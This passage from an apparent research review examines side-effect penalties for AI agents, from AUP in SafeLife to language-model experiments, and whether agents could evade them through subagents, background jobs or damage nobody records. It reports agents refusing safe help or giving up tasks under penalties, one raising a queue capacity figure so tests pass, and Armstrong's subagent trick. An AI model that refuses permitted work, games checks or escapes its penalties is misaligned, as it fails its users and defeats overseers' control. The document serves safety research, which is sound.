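| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% as much | 39% as many |

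Agents trained with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on the boards with spawners, but they did less damage than AUP agents on two of the three static tasks. AUP agents became more cautious at a final weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised the researchers because extra rewards had helped in the small gridworlds.

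This is good evidence that AUP can reduce accidental damage in a complicated world, but weak evidence about evasion. The stepwise comparison did not cancel earlier penalties when the agent undid damage, so the agent could gain nothing by offsetting afterwards. Turner and colleagues warned that the penalty might miss effects far from the agent, but the separate count of green cells would have registered many such effects. The nearest thing in SafeLife to a subagent is a Game of Life pattern that travels across the grid or keeps producing new patterns, and neither study reports an agent that used one to escape its penalty.

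### Tasks whose true objective arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem a side-effect penalty is supposed to solve. In their model, a person knows the true objective, but the agent knows only how likely each possible objective is. The person reveals the true one later, and the agent pursues it from then on. If the chance of this is *p* at every step, the agent's best plan until then is to maximize

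$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)*γ*. The first average is the reward that state *s* brings now, taken over all the possible objectives. The second is how well the agent could do from that state once it knows which objective is the true one.

Suppose that deleting the backups on the company server leaves a disk worth 1 now and 20 later, on average, while clearing only the temporary files leaves one worth 0.6 now and 26 later. If *p* is the probability of a correction soon, keeping the backups is better when 6*p* exceeds 0.4(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 1/16. The agent should therefore keep its options open if it expects a correction soon and delete the backups if it expects none.

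The researchers tested AUP by this standard in two gridworlds, where they revealed the objective after ten steps. With 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in a world with a crate that could get stuck in a corner. In a world with a person walking back and forth, it did so only 49% of the time. The researchers did not prove that AUP solves their problem, and they left tests in SafeLife to later work.

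The model gives a reason to penalize lost abilities, but not gained ones. It rewards an agent for becoming more able to pursue future objectives, so a subagent that gave its maker more options would raise the maker's score. Neither gridworld let the agent build a subagent. The researchers warned that an agent rewarded this way might prevent people from correcting it.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers still use such penalties. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing and penalizes the average loss in estimated value. Other recent experiments use language models instead.

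### A penalty on harmful favours

Language models can respond to a penalty described in words, so researchers can test one without training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* did this with pairs of agents working in small, invented code repositories. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other agent, the owner, controls. A reviewer should handle such changes but is unavailable. The owner can make the change as a favour, but this bypasses the intended procedure.

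In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful change would satisfy the requester without harm. In one task, the requester's service needs to fetch 1,000 items per page, and the owner can either raise the limit for every service or add a separate limit for this one.

Each agent earned 10 points for every hidden test that its own work passed. Under the penalty, the absent teams' tests also ran after each task, and each failure cost both agents 10 points. The agents saw a running record of these losses. In two other conditions nobody lost points, but the agents received a report on the failures from the previous task. Raw feedback named the failed tests and the files behind them, and causal feedback also identified the exact change responsible. Each condition covered 200 trap tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Converted from percentages to counts,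 the results were:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the favour rate from 77.5% to 70.5% and the requesters' success rate by the same amount. Causal feedback prevented nearly as much harm while the agents helped each other more often. Agents also learned from the penalty record that something had broken, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing points from that of learning about the damage. Raw feedback cut the harmful share to 25.5% without any loss of points, which suggests that information accounted for much of the reduction.

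In the transcripts, agents responded to the penalty in two ways. Some found safer changes, such as adding an optional setting to a shared function instead of altering it for everyone. Others stopped helping even when help was safe. In one task, the owner made a harmless change without the penalty, but with it the owner only endorsed the proposal and left the requester appealing to the absent reviewer.

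Asking for a favour is a form of delegation, but it did not avoid the penalty here because the penalty applied to both agents, whoever edited the file. The experiment therefore supports penalising harm to the world instead of one agent's actions. Under a shared penalty, each agent could still leave the problem to the other, as happened in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. The agents in this experiment could read and edit files, run tests and send messages, but had no tool for starting a new agent. They could have avoided the penalty by repairing damage before the tests ran, but causing temporary damage would have brought them no reward.

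One case points to a possible gap. A service needed a larger share of a message queue, which would have left less capacity for other services. Agents under the penalty gave it that share but also raised the queue's total capacity from 1,200 to 1,680 in the configuration file, and the absent team's tests passed. On a real system, raising that number would help only if the extra capacity existed.

The result comes from one model, which was given the penalty in its instructions but not trained on it. Models also differ a great deal without a penalty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks. Keeping the reviewer available worked better than the penalty. In a smaller comparison with 100 tasks per condition, it eliminated favours and raised the requesters' success rate from 54% to 93%.

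### Training language models against a penalty

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models with a penalty for bad actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, and training makes any action that breaks a rule less likely. The model also earns credit for following certain rules and a separate reward for completing the task.

One experiment tested a side-effect penalty on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer shell. The rules penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or a database. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the random variation between runs. The agent issued about 13 productive commands per episode with the penalty and 4 without it, so it had not simply become passive.

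Other experiments by Li and Shi showed how such a penalty can fail:

- **No task reward.** In a theorem-proving test, a penalty for errors without any reward for success led the agent to stop attempting proofs in all three runs.
- **Unsuitable rules.** An airline service agent that had to follow general rules, such as confirming before acting, learned to avoid the risky actions altogether.
- **A model as judge.** In a customer-service test, a copy of the model caught every violation but also flagged some innocent actions. Agents trained on its verdicts completed no tasks, while those trained on fixed rules completed 33%.
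- **Credit without results.** A larger agent that earned credit for running tests and editing code did much more of both, but it fixed no bugs.

The TerminalBench agent had more ways to evade its penalty than any other agent discussed here, because a shell lets its user start background programs, schedule jobs or put a deletion inside a script. The rules check only the command and the state of the system before it runs, so they could miss damage that comes later. Li and Shi do not report whether any agent tried this. If the same rules supply both the penalty and the count of violations, as they seem to, a successful evasion would not be counted as a violation. A model that solves only about one task in ten is probably too weak to find many such evasions, so the low violation count is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

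### Penalties while the agent is running

The adjustable penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* works on language-model agents without retraining them. Its scores come from several overseers, which can be weaker models and which rate each proposed action and a safe default. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and its weight *β* changes after each step *t*:

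$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here *ℓ* is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, *α* is the violation rate that the designer will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and *η* = 1, a violation raises the weight by 0.95 and a clean step lowers it by 0.05, so 19 clean steps cancel one violation. Adding up the adjustments over *T* steps gives

$$\text{Average violation rate} = \alpha + \frac{\beta_T - \beta_0}{\eta T}$$

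If the default is safe, the weight cannot keep rising, because at a high enough weight the agent always chooses the default. The last term therefore shrinks as the run gets longer, and the violation rate ends up at or below the target.

In a modified version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that record unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving reward. In both tests, the violation rate closely matched the target.

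The SWE-bench result is the best evidence so far that a penalty can restrain an uncooperative agent. But the agent only proposed code changes for the overseers to score, and the guarantee covers only violations that somebody observes. If a subagent did damage that nobody recorded, *ℓ* would stay at 0, and the method would keep relaxing the penalty.

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also left the agent's training unchanged. The agent looks for the action with the highest task reward minus side effects, with language models judging both. It first writes a few safety rules for its task, then drafts several actions, combines and revises them, and lets GPT-4o choose the best. On ToolEmu, which simulates an agent's tools, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4 and from 33.1% to 6.3% for Llama 3.1, with little change in helpfulness.

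These are old models, and their tools were simulated, so the test did not show what they would do if they could really delegate. GPT-4 also judged whether the final behaviour was unsafe, so any harm that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o tend to overlook would be missing from the results.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* scores side effects without using a language model as judge. Each tool has a label showing whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. A program replays the agent's actions and flags problems such as deleting an event without the user's confirmation. Training on good examples raised a small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Additional training against bad examples did not help, and safe behavior carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools.

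The office and shopping tools in this test could not start a subagent. If a designer added a tool that could, its declaration would have to cover everything the subagent might do, or the program would miss any damage from actions it left out.

### An experiment on delegation

None of these studies tested whether a penalized agent would escape the penalty by building subagents when given a tool for doing so. Armstrong's argument therefore still rests on his worked examples. A direct test could use the company server, with a command that lets the agent start a subagent and a penalty that counts only the original agent's impact.

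The researchers would need to measure the harm independently, for instance by trying to restore the other team's data. They would also need to know how often the agent delegates for ordinary reasons. Let *H* be how often it delegates harmful jobs and *N* how often it delegates harmless ones, each measured with and without the penalty. The delegation due to evasion is roughly

$$(H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}) - (N_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}})$$

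If the penalty raised the delegation of harmful jobs from 20% to 50% and of harmless jobs from 20% to 25%, the increase for harmful jobs would be 25 percentage points larger. An evading agent should also delegate more harmful work as the penalty's weight rises. If the researchers then extended the penalty to subagents, that delegation should fall, unless the agent switched to something the new rule did not cover, such as a scheduled job or a request to a person.

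The test should include agents that have trained on the penalty for a long time, because an agent that has only read about it has had no chance to discover which ways of evading it work. The test would also need many runs. If an agent evaded the penalty in 1% of runs, 200 independent runs would have a 13% chance of showing no evasion, and it would take about 300 to bring that chance below 5%.

Researchers could also check for Armstrong's trick, in which the subagent stops acting if its maker starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. They could save the server's state just after an agent has started a subagent, then run the server forward from that state twice, once with the maker doing nothing and once with the maker pursuing an auxiliary goal. If the subagent deletes the backups only in the first run, it was probably programmed to keep the maker's penalty low.
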